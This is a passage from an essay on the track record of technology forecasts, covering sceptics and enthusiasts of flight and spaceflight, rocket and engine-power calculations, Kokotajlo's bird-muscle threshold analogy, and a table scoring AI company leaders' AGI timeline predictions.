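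This was a claim about usefulness, so a short flight by a single pilot would not refute it. But the reasoning depends on centuries of failure being a fair guide to the next few years, even though the technology had changed. Chanute's 1904 survey, reprinted by Today in Science History, describes how the Brazilian Alberto Santos-Dumont fitted an airship with a petrol engine and won a prize in 1901 for travelling three and a half miles and back in half an hour. Melville's article appeared later that year.

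Lord Kelvin, the British physicist, is the most quoted sceptic, usually for the sentence "Heavier-than-air flying machines are impossible." The quotation is typically dated to 1895 with no source, as in GreenBiz's *Quote for Sept. 22, 2010* (2010). In *The Wright Flyer*, a Straight Dope message board discussion, Mr. Miskatonic complained that collections of Kelvin's sayings mostly cite one another. He found a source for only one of Kelvin's remarks on flight, and it was a different remark. The sentence should therefore not count as a forecast by Kelvin unless someone finds where he said it.

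Kelvin's sourced remark comes from a letter of 8 December 1896, reproduced in *Major B. F. S. Baden-Powell, Honorary Fellow* (Pritchard, 1956). Baden Baden-Powell, an army officer who experimented with man-lifting kites, had invited him to join the Aeronautical Society. Kelvin replied that he had "not the smallest molecule of faith" in aerial navigation other than ballooning, expected no good results from the trials he had heard of, and would not care to be a member.

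In the letter, Kelvin expresses strong disbelief in flight but does not call it impossible, and he gives no argument, so there is no premise to test. He went further in a 1902 newspaper interview. EAA quotes him as saying that "no balloon and no aeroplane will ever be practically successful", although he had exempted balloons six years earlier. In the video *physicists don't know how planes work*, Collier dates the interview to 26 April and reads out Kelvin's answer, "not possible", when asked whether an airship could be guided across the Atlantic. The British airship R34 made the crossing in July 1919.

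The *New York Times* came closest to giving a date. On 7 October 1903 Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, launched a full-sized flying machine from a houseboat, and it fell into the Potomac River. Two days later the newspaper published *Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly*, an unsigned editorial that called the attempt a "ridiculous fiasco". As EAA quotes it, the editorial accepted that Langley and his pilot had "undoubtedly worked out the equations of levitation". It argued that the machine probably failed because nobody could make wood, iron and canvas match the calculations.

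The editorial then supposed that a bird with rudimentary wings might need a thousand years to evolve easy flight, and a bird with no wings ten thousand. From this it "assumed" that mathematicians and mechanics would need one to ten million years. The writer multiplied both figures by a thousand without giving a reason, and the tone suggests a joke more than an estimate. The comparison also fails because an engineer can change a wing in an afternoon and test it the next day, while a bird species changes only over generations.

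The *Times* made a better argument on 10 December, after Langley's machine had crashed again and a week before the Wrights flew. Engineers make each part stronger than it should need to be, because every structure has a weakest spot. In its second editorial, the *Times* argued that an aeroplane with this margin of safety would be too heavy to fly. The difficulty is real, and aircraft designers still work with smaller margins than bridge builders do. But the newspaper gave no figures to show that an adequate margin would weigh too much.

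### The rocket that had nothing to push against

In 1919 the Smithsonian published a paper by the American physicist Robert Goddard that discussed reaching extreme altitudes with rockets and raised the idea of sending one to the Moon. The *New York Times* objected in an editorial on 13 January 1920 that a rocket would not work in space because it would have nothing to push against. The newspaper accused Goddard of lacking the knowledge taught in high schools.

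The premise that a rocket needs air to push against is false. A rocket throws gas backwards, and the gas pushes it forwards with equal force. Surrounding air only hinders it. Goddard had already fired small rockets in a vacuum and measured their thrust. The *Times* published a correction on 17 July 1969, the day after Apollo 11 left for the Moon.

The same principle gives the rocket equation, which the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published in 1903. Each small amount of gas that leaves the rocket adds a little speed, and it adds more as the rocket gets lighter. The sum of all these steps is:

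change in speed = exhaust speed × ln(mass at start ÷ mass at end)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the mass at the start divided by the mass at the end is the mass ratio. Turned round, the equation gives the mass ratio for a journey:

mass ratio = e^(change in speed ÷ exhaust speed), where e is about 2.72

A rocket must reach about 7.8 kilometres per second to stay in a low orbit. Gravity and air resistance on the way up raise the speed its engines must supply to about 9.4. Kerosene and liquid oxygen give an exhaust speed of about 3 kilometres per second, so the mass ratio (the rocket's mass with propellant divided by its mass without it) is e^(9.4 ÷ 3), or about 23. Propellant would have to make up 96% of the rocket, leaving 4% for tanks, engines and cargo. This is extremely hard to achieve with a single stage, so engineers divide the rocket into several and drop each one when it is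 empty. If two stages each supply half of the speed, each needs a mass ratio of only about 4.8.

### Bickerton's sum

A. W. Bickerton, a chemist who had taught in New Zealand, used energy to argue against a Moon rocket in a 1926 paper for the British Association for the Advancement of Science. Arthur C. Clarke later made the passage famous in his book *Profiles of the Future*. Bickerton's figures were sound:

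- To escape the Earth, an object must travel at about 7 miles (11.3 kilometres) per second.
- At that speed, each gram has 15,180 calories of energy.
- Nitroglycerine, one of the most powerful explosives, releases less than 1,500 calories per gram.

He concluded that the explosive, even with nothing to carry, had only a tenth of the energy needed to escape the Earth, and that the proposal was therefore basically impossible.

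Bickerton claimed that no amount of explosive would be enough, because he assumed that the explosive had to make the whole journey. But a rocket expels nearly all its propellant early on, and part of the propellant's energy goes to what remains. Energy rises with the square of speed, so by Bickerton's own numbers, an ideal engine that turned all of nitroglycerine's energy into the motion of its exhaust would produce an exhaust speed of about 3.5 kilometres per second. Escape speed is 3.2 times as high, so the rocket equation gives a mass ratio of e^3.2, or about 24. Without losses to gravity and air, a rocket with a mass of 24 kilograms at launch could therefore send one kilogram out of the Earth's gravity. A real rocket would need a larger launch mass.

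In a 1941 article in the *Philosophical Magazine*, the Canadian astronomer J. W. Campbell calculated that a rocket would have to weigh about a million tons at take-off for every pound it brought back from a trip to the Moon. Apollo 11 weighed about 2,900 tonnes at launch and returned a capsule of about 5 tonnes, or roughly a quarter of a tonne per pound.

Campbell was therefore wrong by a factor of several million, but such an error is easy to make because the mass ratio in the rocket equation grows exponentially with the ratio of total speed change to exhaust speed. His answer implies a mass ratio of about two billion, which means a total speed change 21 times the exhaust speed. For Apollo, the overall mass ratio was about 580, which means a speed change only 6.4 times the exhaust speed. Assumptions that were too pessimistic by a factor of little more than three thus made his answer millions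 of times too large. Engineers could choose better propellants and a more efficient route, and could use the atmosphere instead of fuel to slow the returning capsule.

When Richard Woolley arrived in Britain in January 1956 to become Astronomer Royal, he told reporters that space travel was "utter bilge". His objection was about money, although people often quote it as a claim about physics. He didn't think anyone would ever pay for space travel, and he thought astronomers would learn more if they spent the same amount on telescopes. Sputnik 1 went into orbit 21 months after his remark, and the United States went on to spend about $25 billion on Apollo.

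### Which claims aged worst

| Sceptic | Main claim | Event that contradicted it | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific American, 1869 | Materials not good enough | Wrights' first flight, 1903 | 34 years |
| Le Conte, 1888 | Physically impossible | Wrights' first flight, 1903 | 15 years |
| Newcomb, 1901 | Materials not good enough | Wrights' first flight, 1903 | 2 years |
| Melville, 1901 | No commercial or military use | Italian pilots bomb targets in Libya, 1911 | 10 years |
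| *New York Times*, October 1903 | Materials and workmanship not good enough | Wrights' first flight, 1903 | 69 days |
| *New York Times*, 1920 | Physically impossible | German V-2 rocket reaches space, 1944 | 24 years |
| Bickerton, 1926 | Physically impossible | Soviet probe Luna 1 escapes the Earth, 1959 | 33 years |
| Campbell, 1941 | Rocket impossibly large | Apollo 11, 1969 | 28 years |
| Woolley, 1956 | Nobody will pay | Apollo 11, 1969 | 13 years |

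The claims of physical impossibility held up worst, even though events took decades to contradict some of them. Bickerton's argument and the 1920 editorial were wrong when they appeared, and a reader could have shown this with a physics textbook of the time.

Claims about materials were more reasonable, because a machine may be impossible to build until a better metal or engine exists. But these writers tended to name the wrong obstacle. In 1869, Scientific American concluded that people would not fly until someone discovered a material as strong and light for its size as a goose quill. The Wrights used wood, cloth and wire, all of which were on sale in 1869. The basic numbers could also be poor. According to the same article, the French physicist Charles-Augustin de Coulomb had calculated that supporting a man in the air would take a surface of about 2.5 million square feet, but people had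 since descended safely from great heights under about 270 square feet.

One successful flight was enough to show that flight was physically possible, but people still debated with each new budget whether it was worth the money. Woolley was wrong that nobody would pay for spaceflight, but his doubts about its value have held up better. Governments stopped paying for people to walk on the Moon in 1972, and it is still fair to ask whether telescopes would have taught us more for the money. Melville's doubts about commercial flight also remained reasonable for some years after the first aeroplanes flew.

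The waits in the table range from 69 days to 34 years, so hearing that an invention was impossible would not have told anyone when to expect it. The table also can't show how often such claims are wrong, because it contains only claims that failed. EAA draws on Clarke's proposed law that a distinguished but elderly scientist who calls something impossible is very probably wrong. Newcomb gave a counterexample in the same article in which he doubted the aeroplane. Congress had paid for an expedition to Texas to make rain by exploding dynamite in the sky, and Newcomb sided, correctly, with the scientists who had been ridiculed for calling the idea absurd.

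He also objected to the argument that "we have seen many wonders, therefore nothing is impossible". This objection is sound, because past surprises show that confident experts can be wrong, not that any particular machine will work.

### Whether the sceptics spoke for engineers

The Wikipedia article *Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly* describes the engineers and scientists of the time as pessimistic about flight, and names Newcomb, Kelvin and Melville as notable critics. Only Melville was an engineer by profession, although Kelvin did important engineering work on the telegraph. Among the critics of spaceflight, Campbell and Woolley were astronomers and Bickerton was a chemist. Astronomers know how objects move through space, but their work gives them no special knowledge of engines or lightweight structures.

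Some distinguished engineers were hopeful. Fijnje, a retired Dutch engineer who had held the highest post in his country's public service, reviewed the subject from the first balloons to the early 1890s and expected mechanical flight to be solved soon, according to the man who translated his book in 1894. Chanute reached a similar view before he had heard of the Wrights. The engineering press was divided. In 1890 *The Engineer*, a New York magazine, republished Le Conte's proof with a comment that the argument was strong but that a real test was near. Its editors added in brackets that they saw no sign of such a test.

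Nobody surveyed engineers on the question, so we can't say what share of them agreed with Melville. Few people took flight seriously enough to join the Aeronautical Society. Pritchard records that when Kelvin received his invitation, six of the eleven council members had just resigned and the society had five guineas in the bank. By March 1897 it had 39 members. Most British engineers had probably never examined the problem, so we can infer little from their silence about what they would have concluded.

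The sceptics of 1901 to 1903 fit Yudkowsky's picture of outsiders who judge an invention by what they themselves know. Newcomb and Chanute accepted the same law about weight and wing area, but Chanute had seen the Wrights' new machine. He visited their camp in November 1903, a month after Newcomb published his second article, and called the machine the most promising attempt at flight yet made.

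## Dates given by inventors and enthusiasts

Octave Chanute had more faith in flying machines than Newcomb did, but he avoided dates. In September 1901 he told a meeting of engineers in Chicago that there was "some hope" that people would eventually fly, "for some limited purposes at least". He was introducing Wilbur Wright, who had told his brother a few weeks earlier that nobody would fly for fifty years.

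In his lecture *Some Aeronautical Experiments* (1901), Wilbur Wright divided the problem of flight into wings, power and control, and said that the first two were partly solved. He thought a six-horsepower engine weighing 100 pounds would probably be enough, and called such an engine "entirely practicable". Once someone learned to balance and steer the machine, he said, "the age of flying machines will have arrived".

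### What went wrong at Kitty Hawk

In July and August 1901, the Wrights tested a glider near Kitty Hawk, North Carolina. It was the largest anyone had tried to fly, and it had three problems.

The first was lift. The brothers calculated that a wind of 17 miles per hour would hold up the glider and its pilot, 240 pounds in all, with the wings tilted at three degrees, but it would not hold up even the empty glider, which weighed 100 pounds.

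The glider also kept diving into the sand. Its steering worked only if the centre of pressure, the point where the lift effectively acts, moved forward as the wings tilted less. On these deeply curved wings, the centre of pressure moved backwards at small angles, which pushed the nose down. The brothers fixed this by flattening the wings, and then made a glide of 389 feet.

The Wrights could not solve the third problem. To turn, the pilot twisted the wings so that one side lifted more than the other. According to the National Park Service's *What Dreams We Have*, the glider started to turn as Wilbur intended and then swung the opposite way, because the two wings had different amounts of drag. This was a serious setback, since the Wrights thought they had already solved control.

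The Wright brothers considered the season a failure, although Chanute, who had watched some of the flights, assured them that nobody had done better. Wilbur made his gloomy forecast on the way home.

By the time of the lecture, less than a month later, Wilbur had largely explained why he had measured about a third of the expected lift. He thought the brothers' wind gauge read nearly 15% too high, a standard figure for air pressure was at least 20% too high, and the German glider pilot Otto Lilienthal's figure for curved wings was nearly 50% too high. Lift depends on the square of the wind speed, so correcting these errors would reduce the expected lift to about 42% of the original figure (1 ÷ 1.15² ÷ 1.2 ÷ 1.5). He also thought that placing one wing above the other reduced the lift further.

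The brothers then built a wind tunnel, tested 38 model wings, and used the results to design a much better glider for 1902. Wilbur had made his forecast when he knew that his figures were wrong but not why, so he could hardly have judged how long they would take to correct.

### A forecast remembered after success

Wilbur's remark has a third version besides "50 years" and "a thousand years". Mississippi State University's *Not within a Thousand Years* quotes him recalling that he had predicted people would fly some day, but not "within our lifetime". The magazine Flying dates this recollection to about ten years after the event. Orville lived until January 1948, so, read literally, this version puts the first flight only a few years before the date implied by "50 years". The "thousand years" version comes from Orville's memory, and Mississippi State compares the way the phrase grew to a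 fisherman's story about the fish that got away.

All three versions date from after the Wrights had flown, when the story showed how hard the work had been and how modest the inventor was. Letters from the time reflect the discouragement but don't support the forecast date. Orville wrote to his sister on 28 July 1901 that the first experiments were "rather disappointing" and that the machine at times seemed entirely beyond control, according to the Historical Marker Database's *The 1901 Glider*. Wilbur had been more confident in September 1900, when he told his father he was certain he could get well ahead of all earlier experimenters, even if complete success did not come at once. If asked for a date that month, or after the Chicago lecture, he might have given one much earlier than 1951.

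Wilbur still made predictions after 1901, although he told his Paris audience that he had stopped. In January 1908, while trying to sell flying machines to governments, he predicted in a letter to Chanute that governments would each spend "many times $200,000" on them within fifteen years (Wright (1908), in *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*). He was right about at least his own country, where Congress voted $640 million for military aviation in 1917, six years before his deadline.

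### The optimists before 1903

Other people who worked on flight expected it much sooner. Sir George Cayley, the English pioneer who worked out the basic layout of the modern aeroplane, wrote in an 1809 letter (reprinted by Great Aviation Quotes) that he was "perfectly confident" that people would soon travel by air with their families and goods, at 20 to 100 miles per hour. Samuel Langley flew a large steam-driven model in 1896 and wrote in *McClure's Magazine* the next year that the "great universal highway overhead" would soon be opened.

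In *The Early History of the Airplane*, the Wrights describe "high hope that the age of flying was at hand" at one point between 1885 and 1900. That hope faded after Hiram Maxim, the inventor of the machine gun, gave up on a flying machine that had cost him $100,000, and after gliding accidents killed Lilienthal and the English engineer Percy Pilcher. Wilbur therefore made his forecast at a low point, after fifteen years of activity.

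H. G. Wells, a novelist who followed the experiments from a distance, made the best forecast of the period. In *Anticipations* (1901), he wrote that few people who knew the work of Langley, Lilienthal, Pilcher, Maxim and Chanute would doubt that "long before the year A.D. 2000, and very probably before 1950", an aeroplane would have "soared and come home safe and sound". If coming home means returning to the starting point, the Wrights first did this in September 1904, when they flew a full circle.

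Wells was right that flight would come before 1950, whereas Wilbur wrongly expected none before about 1951. People sometimes treat Wells's statement as a forecast for 1950 itself and mock it for being so late. That reading gives him a signed error of −47 years and an error ratio of 0.04, almost the same as Wilbur's. Wells also came close to giving probabilities, with one date by which he thought flight very likely and a later one by which he thought it almost certain. He expected less of aeroplanes as transport, and The Wilson Quarterly's *A Solid B+ for Prediction* notes that he left the subject to a footnote.

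### Dates for rockets

Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who published the rocket equation, set his novel *Beyond the Earth* in 2017 and the years after. In it, an international group of scientists builds spaceships and travels around the Earth, to the Moon and then through the solar system (publisher's note in a later Russian edition, *Вне Земли*, Tsiolkovsky 1958). Space Daily's *Looking up a century ago* treats the date as a forecast and finds it 60 years too late, counting from Sputnik. It was 56 years too late counting from Gagarin's flight, which is a closer match because the novel's travellers are people. But Tsiolkovsky may have chosen the date to suit the story, and his team includes great scientists from as far back as the sixteenth century.

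According to RussianSpaceWeb, Tsiolkovsky gave up his "pessimistic views" in July 1935, two months before he died, and expected results "within a few decades". The Soviet Union launched Sputnik 22 years later.

Hermann Oberth used the same phrase in 1923, in a book on rockets that began as a doctoral thesis. History of Information's *From Oberth's "The Rocket in Interplanetary Space"* records that the University of Heidelberg rejected the thesis and that Oberth paid to publish the book. The English translation, *The Rocket into Planetary Space*, opens with four claims. The first three, which Oberth did not date, are that existing technology could send machines above the atmosphere, that improved machines could leave the Earth's gravity, and that they could carry people. The fourth is that building them might become profitable under certain economic conditions, which "might arise within a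 few decades". The first commercial communications satellite, Early Bird, went into orbit in 1965.

Robert Goddard, who flew the first liquid-fuelled rocket in 1926, was even more cautious. He wrote to H. G. Wells in 1932 that aiming at the stars was a problem that would occupy generations.

Wernher von Braun, who had led the development of the V-2 rocket, wrote in the mass-market American magazine *Collier's* in March 1952 that the Earth would have a new artificial companion in the sky within 10 or 15 years. He was describing a rotating, wheel-shaped space station 250 feet across, with a crew of about 80. Quoted alone, the prediction sounds like a forecast of the first satellite, which came only five years later. The Soviet Union launched the first space station, Salyut 1, in 1971, but it held three people and had no wheel. Von Braun's dates were too pessimistic for a satellite, a few years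 too optimistic for any crewed station, and badly wrong for the station he described, which nobody has built.

He was much more cautious about Mars. He wrote in *Collier's* in April 1954 that people would certainly go, but that they would not be ready for a century or more.

Arthur C. Clarke, who promoted spaceflight in fiction and non-fiction, gave at least two dates for reaching the Moon. In his novel *Prelude to Space*, written in 1947, the first expedition leaves in 1978. A chart in his *Profiles of the Future* (1962) put a lunar landing at about 1970 and landings on the planets at about 1980. The 1962 date for the Moon took little foresight, because President Kennedy had already committed the United States to getting there before the decade ended.

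### Testing two claims about inventors

People who cite Wilbur often claim that insiders are too pessimistic before the first success, while others claim that enthusiasts become too optimistic after it. In the table, the first success is the first powered flight for aviation and Sputnik for spaceflight. The table uses Mullins's dictionary to turn phrases such as "soon" into dates, and measures ranges from their midpoint.

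| Forecaster and year | Event | Date named | Actual date | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before the first success** | | | | |
| Cayley, 1809 | Travel by flying machine | "Soon" (1812) | 1903 at the earliest | At least 31 |
| Langley, 1897 | Air open to travel | "Soon" (1900) | 1903 at the earliest | At least 2.0 |
| Wilbur Wright, 1901 | Powered flight | 1951 | 1903 | 0.04 |
| Wells, 1901 | Successful aeroplane | Before 1950 | 1903 | Correct |
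| Tsiolkovsky, 1920 (novel) | People in space | 2017 | 1961 | 0.42 |
| Oberth, 1923 | Profitable space rockets | "A few decades" (1953) | 1965 | 1.4 |
| Tsiolkovsky, 1935 | Spaceflight | "A few decades" (1965) | 1957 | 0.73 |
| Clarke, 1947 (novel) | People on the Moon | 1978 | 1969 | 0.71 |
| Von Braun, 1952 | Crewed space station | 1962–67 | 1971 | 1.5 |
| Von Braun, 1954 | People on Mars | 2054 or later | Not yet | Not due |
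| **After the first success** | | | | |
| Wilbur Wright, 1908 | Large government spending on aircraft | By 1923 | 1917 (United States) | Correct |
| Magazine writer, 1911 | New York to London as quick as New York to Chicago | 1950 | By 1950 | Correct |
| Magazine writer, 1911 | Aircraft 1,000 feet long | 1950 | Not yet | At least 2.9 |
| Clarke, 1962 | People on the Moon | 1970 | 1969 | 0.9 |
| Clarke, 1962 | People on other planets | 1980 | Not yet | At least 3.6 |
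| O'Neill, 1974 | Space colony of 10,000 people | 1988 at the earliest | Not yet | At least 3.7 |

Eight of the forecasts made before the first success have an error ratio. Four of the events came sooner than forecast and four came later, and the median ratio is about 1.1. This doesn't support the claim that insiders are too pessimistic. Of the three forecasters who built flying machines before 1903, only Wilbur Wright was too pessimistic.

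Dropping two rows can turn the even split into a majority either way, though. Without the two novels, two events came early and four late, but if we instead leave out Cayley and Langley, who said only "soon", four came early and two late.

The evidence is slightly better on whether informed forecasts get shorter as an invention approaches, a question left over from Grace's dispute with Yudkowsky. Between 1920 and 1935, Tsiolkovsky moved his forecast date for spaceflight about half a century earlier, and between 1947 and 1962, Clarke moved his date for the Moon landing eight years earlier. Both changes were in the right direction. In aviation, however, Cayley said "soon" 94 years before the first flight, and Wilbur Wright said "50 years" two years before it.

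The second claim rests on six forecasts by four people. Three were correct or nearly so, and the other three have not come true. The 1911 forecasts come from a magazine article reproduced by JF Ptak Science Books (2019). The article reports the aviator Charles K. Hamilton's opinion that designers could enlarge the aeroplane indefinitely, and describes an imagined 1950 in which thousand-foot airships bring London as near to New York as Chicago was in 1911. The fastest trains from New York to Chicago took about 18 hours, and by 1950 airliners could reach London in less time, but no aeroplane has come near that size. Gerard O'Neill, a Princeton physicist, published his date for a space colony in *Physics Today*. He called it the earliest possible date, so strictly speaking he was not wrong.

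The forecasts that came true described things that governments or airlines wanted to pay for. Nobody paid for the bigger versions of what already existed, or the much more distant journeys, that the failed forecasts described. The accuracy of Clarke's date for landing on the planets also depends on whether uncrewed landings count. A Soviet probe reached the surface of Venus in 1970, ten years ahead of his chart.

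Von Braun's change of mind is perhaps the best evidence for the second claim. In 1954 he thought Mars was at least a century away, but in August 1969, two weeks after Apollo 11 returned, he presented a plan to land people there in 1982. That year passed without a landing, and the century he first predicted still has 28 years left. In September 1969 Neil Armstrong told Congress that people expect too much of the coming year and "far too little for the next ten", but expectations for the next ten years of spaceflight proved too high.

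Somebody thought each of these forecasts worth preserving, so the counts don't measure how often inventors are wrong, though they do show that a few well-chosen names can support either claim.

### Dates from the heads of AI companies

The people who run the leading AI companies are also insiders trying to build the technology they forecast, and they have often given dates since 2023. The table uses the same dictionary to convert vague phrases into numbers, so Sam Altman's "few thousand days" becomes 3,000 days.

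| Forecaster and date | Event | Date named | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demis Hassabis (Google DeepMind), May 2023 | AGI | "A few years" to a decade (2026–33) | Not due until 2033 |
| Dario Amodei (Anthropic), August 2023 | AI that seems like a well-educated person in an hour's conversation | 2025–26 | Due, largely correct |
| Elon Musk (xAI), March 2024 | AI smarter than any single person | 2025 | Due, wrong |
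| Sam Altman (OpenAI), September 2024 | Superintelligence | "A few thousand days" (December 2032) | Not due |
| Altman, January 2025 | AI agents join the workforce and change companies' output | 2025 | Due, disputable |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code | By September 2025 | Due, depends on whose code |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes essentially all code | By March 2026 | Due, wrong for software as a whole |
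| Altman, June 2025 | AI systems that find new insights | 2026 | Due, correct |

Of the six forecasts that have come due, two were right, two were wrong, and two depend on how they are interpreted. Amodei's forecast about code is vague, like von Braun's "companion", because he did not say whose code he meant. In October 2025 he said that the 90% figure was already true inside Anthropic, but most of the world's programmers worked elsewhere.

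Several of the forecasts are also too hedged to be proven wrong. Altman wrote that agents "may" join the workforce in 2025, and that superintelligence might take longer than a few thousand days. In an October 2024 essay, Amodei wrote that powerful AI, by which he meant systems more capable than Nobel prizewinners in most fields, could come as early as 2026 but could also take much longer. Mullins's rules don't count statements with "may" or "could" as forecasts, and would also exclude Oberth's claim about profits.

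Of the six forecasts, only Musk's is about AI that surpasses people in general. In March 2024, he expected AI to be smarter than any person in 2025. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, he said instead that this might happen by the end of that year, and would happen by 2027 at the latest. The wait he predicted had hardly shortened, although almost two years had passed.

The heads of AI companies are worth taking seriously partly because they see results before the public does, as Fermi did in 1942. They also need investors and customers to believe that the product is coming. This commercial motive doesn't settle whether a forecast is good, since Wilbur was wrong in 1901, when he had nothing to sell, and right in January 1908, when he had a great deal to sell. But it does affect which forecasts people hear. Wilbur told only his brother about his worst moment of doubt for seven years,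 and a chief executive raising money has stronger reasons to keep such doubts private.

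## Dating flight from engine power

When Wilbur Wright said "fifty years" on the way home from a bad season, he was reporting how hard the problem felt. A threshold forecast uses a measurement instead. The forecaster picks the input that limits the invention, estimates how much of it the invention needs, and extends its past trend to find when the supply will reach that level. Suppose a flying machine needs an engine that weighs at most 15 pounds per horsepower. If the best engines weigh 60 and that figure halves every five years, the machine should be possible in ten years.

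### How much power an aeroplane needs

An aeroplane in level flight must push forward as hard as the air drags it back. The drag equals its weight divided by its lift-to-drag ratio, so a 600-pound machine with a ratio of 6 needs 100 pounds of thrust. Power is thrust times speed, and the engine must supply extra because propellers waste some of it:

power = weight × speed ÷ (lift-to-drag ratio × propeller efficiency)

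The 1903 Flyer weighed about 3,330 newtons with its pilot and moved through the air at about 14 metres per second. A biplane with that many struts and wires has a lift-to-drag ratio of about 6, and the Wrights' propellers turned roughly three-quarters of the engine's power into thrust. The formula gives 10.4 kilowatts (3,330 × 14 ÷ (6 × 0.75)), or 14 horsepower.

Orville Wright later calculated that the engine had delivered 12.05 horsepower. Leonard Hobbs, in *The Wright Brothers' Engines and Their Design* (1971), thought the true figure was probably a little higher, because Orville had worked from tests on the ground and the engine must have turned somewhat faster in flight. Hobbs had spent his career designing aircraft engines. The formula is therefore close, but only for someone who already knows how good the wings and propellers are:

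| Lift-to-drag ratio | Propeller efficiency | Power needed |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 75% | 10 hp |
| 6 | 75% | 14 hp |
| 6 | 50% | 21 hp |
| 4 | 75% | 21 hp |

An inventor with poor propellers would have needed 50% more engine power than the Wrights did. The power needed for flight falls as the rest of the design improves.

Even the Wrights underestimated how much power they would need. According to *The Power to Fly*, from Mac's Motor City Garage, they expected the machine to weigh 700 pounds and to need at least 8 horsepower from an engine of no more than 200 pounds. The finished machine was heavier and used 50% more power. The engine could supply it because, as Hobbs notes, they had given it larger cylinders than 8 horsepower required.

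### Kokotajlo's birds and engines

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, applied this reasoning to AI in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021). He invents two characters, Shorty and Longs, who argue first about flight in the late 1800s and then about AI. Shorty says that once motors have more power for their weight than bird muscle, someone should be able to build a flying machine within a few years. Longs objects that nobody knows how birds soar or steer, and that evolution needed billions of generations to produce them. In the modern version, Shorty expects human-level AI within a few years after computers can train a neural network as large as a human brain for as long as a human lifetime.

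Kokotajlo began with a hunch that engines' low power per unit of weight had held flight back. Halfway through his first draft, he looked up the Wrights' engine and found that this ratio was close to that of bird muscle. He then hired an assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, to collect figures for as many engines as possible, mostly from before 1910. The resulting graph shows engines improving over the years and flight arriving at about the time they matched bird muscle. Kokotajlo concludes that Shorty was "entirely correct" about flight.

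He mainly argues against the claim that AI must be far off because the brain is so complex, mysterious and efficient. He replies that evolution produces complex and efficient designs whether or not a simple, wasteful one would do the job. A brain ten times larger would use ten times the energy and would hardly fit through the birth canal, so evolution favoured cleverer wiring instead. Engineers don't face those limits, and aeroplanes work even though they use energy at a rate that would probably kill a bird.

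Someone who thinks AI is far off because it lacks some property of the brain must therefore show both that transformative AI needs the property and that researchers won't find it soon after computers become large enough. Kokotajlo sketches a version of this argument that he calls good, in which AI couldn't run companies or design chips without the human ability to learn from few examples, and decades of failed attempts suggest that this ability won't come soon. He isn't convinced, partly because he suspects that someone in 1895 could have argued just as plausibly that flight had to wait for bird-like energy efficiency or a way to control the aircraft.

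Nanjajjar lists several weaknesses in the data. He could not find the power or weight of many engines. Most of the steam figures use the weight of a whole locomotive, of which the engine was perhaps half. The level for bird muscle comes from one species, although he doubts that others differ much. These problems would not move the crossing point far, because the graph covers such a large improvement. He calls the case of flight "weak evidence" that AI will arrive when computers match the brain, and says he would need to see whether other machines with a counterpart in nature followed the same pattern.

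### A threshold chosen in advance

Kokotajlo guessed the right variable before he saw the data, but he already knew that aeroplanes had been invented and roughly when. A forecaster in 1880 would have had to choose engine weight over wing shape, materials and steering without knowing which would matter.

Sir George Cayley based his forecast of flight on engine power 94 years before the Wrights flew. In *On Aerial Navigation* (1809), he wrote that people would "soon" travel by air, because all that flight required was an engine with more power for its weight than animal muscle. He estimated that a one-horsepower steam engine, with fuel and water for an hour, would weigh about 163 pounds, little more than a man. It would do the work of six men, so he expected it to lift five.

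That is Shorty's threshold, and Cayley thought engineers could already pass it. He was confident partly because of a report that a Viennese watchmaker named Degen had raised himself into the air by his own strength. The report left out the balloon that carried most of Degen's weight.

Cayley's work on air resistance was much better, and it undermines his forecast. He calculated that a 200-pound machine would stay up if something pulled it along at 35 feet per second with a force of 21 pounds. This takes 1.3 horsepower (21 × 35 ÷ 550), before any losses in the propeller or drag on the body. One horsepower could therefore support about 150 pounds at that speed, which is less than his engine weighed. He also believed he had "long since accomplished" steadiness and steering with his gliders, so he saw no remaining obstacles.

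### Engines light enough to fly

Several engines weighed as little per horsepower as the Wrights' or less, some of them long before 1903. Motor Sport's *Power plants for flying machines* describes a 13-pound, one-horsepower steam engine by John Stringfellow, an English builder of model aircraft. In France, Clément Ader put a 200-pound, 20-horsepower steam engine into a machine that hopped 164 feet in 1890, according to Air Facts Journal. *Note 28*, part of a history of racing engines, gives figures for a 1902 Panhard car engine that work out at 10 pounds per horsepower.

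| Engine | Power | Pounds per horsepower | Result in the air |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stringfellow, steam, 1860s | 1 hp | 13 | Models only |
| Ader, steam, 1890 | 20 hp | 10 | One hop |
| Panhard, petrol, 1902 | 70 hp | 10 | Built for a car |
| Wright brothers, petrol, 1903 | 12 hp | 12–15 | First powered, controlled flight |
| Langley, petrol, 1903 | 52 hp | 2.4–4 | Two crashes |

The steam figures understate the engines' weight if they omit the boiler and water, and a tiny model engine doesn't prove that a large one would be as light for its power. Even so, if the Wrights' engine had the minimum power for its weight that flight required, Ader had reached that level, or come close, thirteen years earlier.

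Wilbur Wright didn't think he was waiting for an engine either. In his Chicago lecture of September 1901, he said several builders had already made motors with half the weight per horsepower that he needed. A threshold forecaster looking only at engines that summer would have said flight could come at any time, which was far closer to the truth than Wilbur's forecast of fifty years.

### Langley's engine and the Wrights'

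Samuel Langley had by far the best engine of 1903. His assistant Charles Manly rebuilt it from an unreliable design by the New York engineer Stephen Balzer. It produced 52.4 horsepower and weighed 207 pounds, according to *Selected Early Engines* (McCutcheon, 2022). Google Arts & Culture gives 2.4 pounds per horsepower, which implies a weight of about 125 pounds, probably without accessories, and says no other engine matched it until 1906. Depending on which weight is used, it had about four to six times as much power per pound as the Wrights' engine.

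The aircraft still crashed on both attempts. According to Monash University, it caught on its launching gear in October and broke up in the air in December. *Note 28* attributes both crashes to a weak structure, not to the engine. *Langley Aerodrome A*, which reproduces text from the US National Air and Space Museum, attributes the failure to Langley putting most of his effort into the engine. He simply enlarged the models that had flown in 1896, though their structure, aerodynamics and controls did not suit a machine big enough to carry a pilot.

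The Wrights worked in the opposite order, starting with control, which they saw as the basic problem. They flew gliders, treating gravity, as Hobbs puts it, as their cheapest and most reliable source of power. After asking manufacturers for an engine without success, they started building their own only just before Christmas 1902 and had it running about two months later. They also designed propellers so efficient that a modest engine was enough. A forecaster comparing the two teams by engine power in November 1903 would have expected Langley to succeed first.

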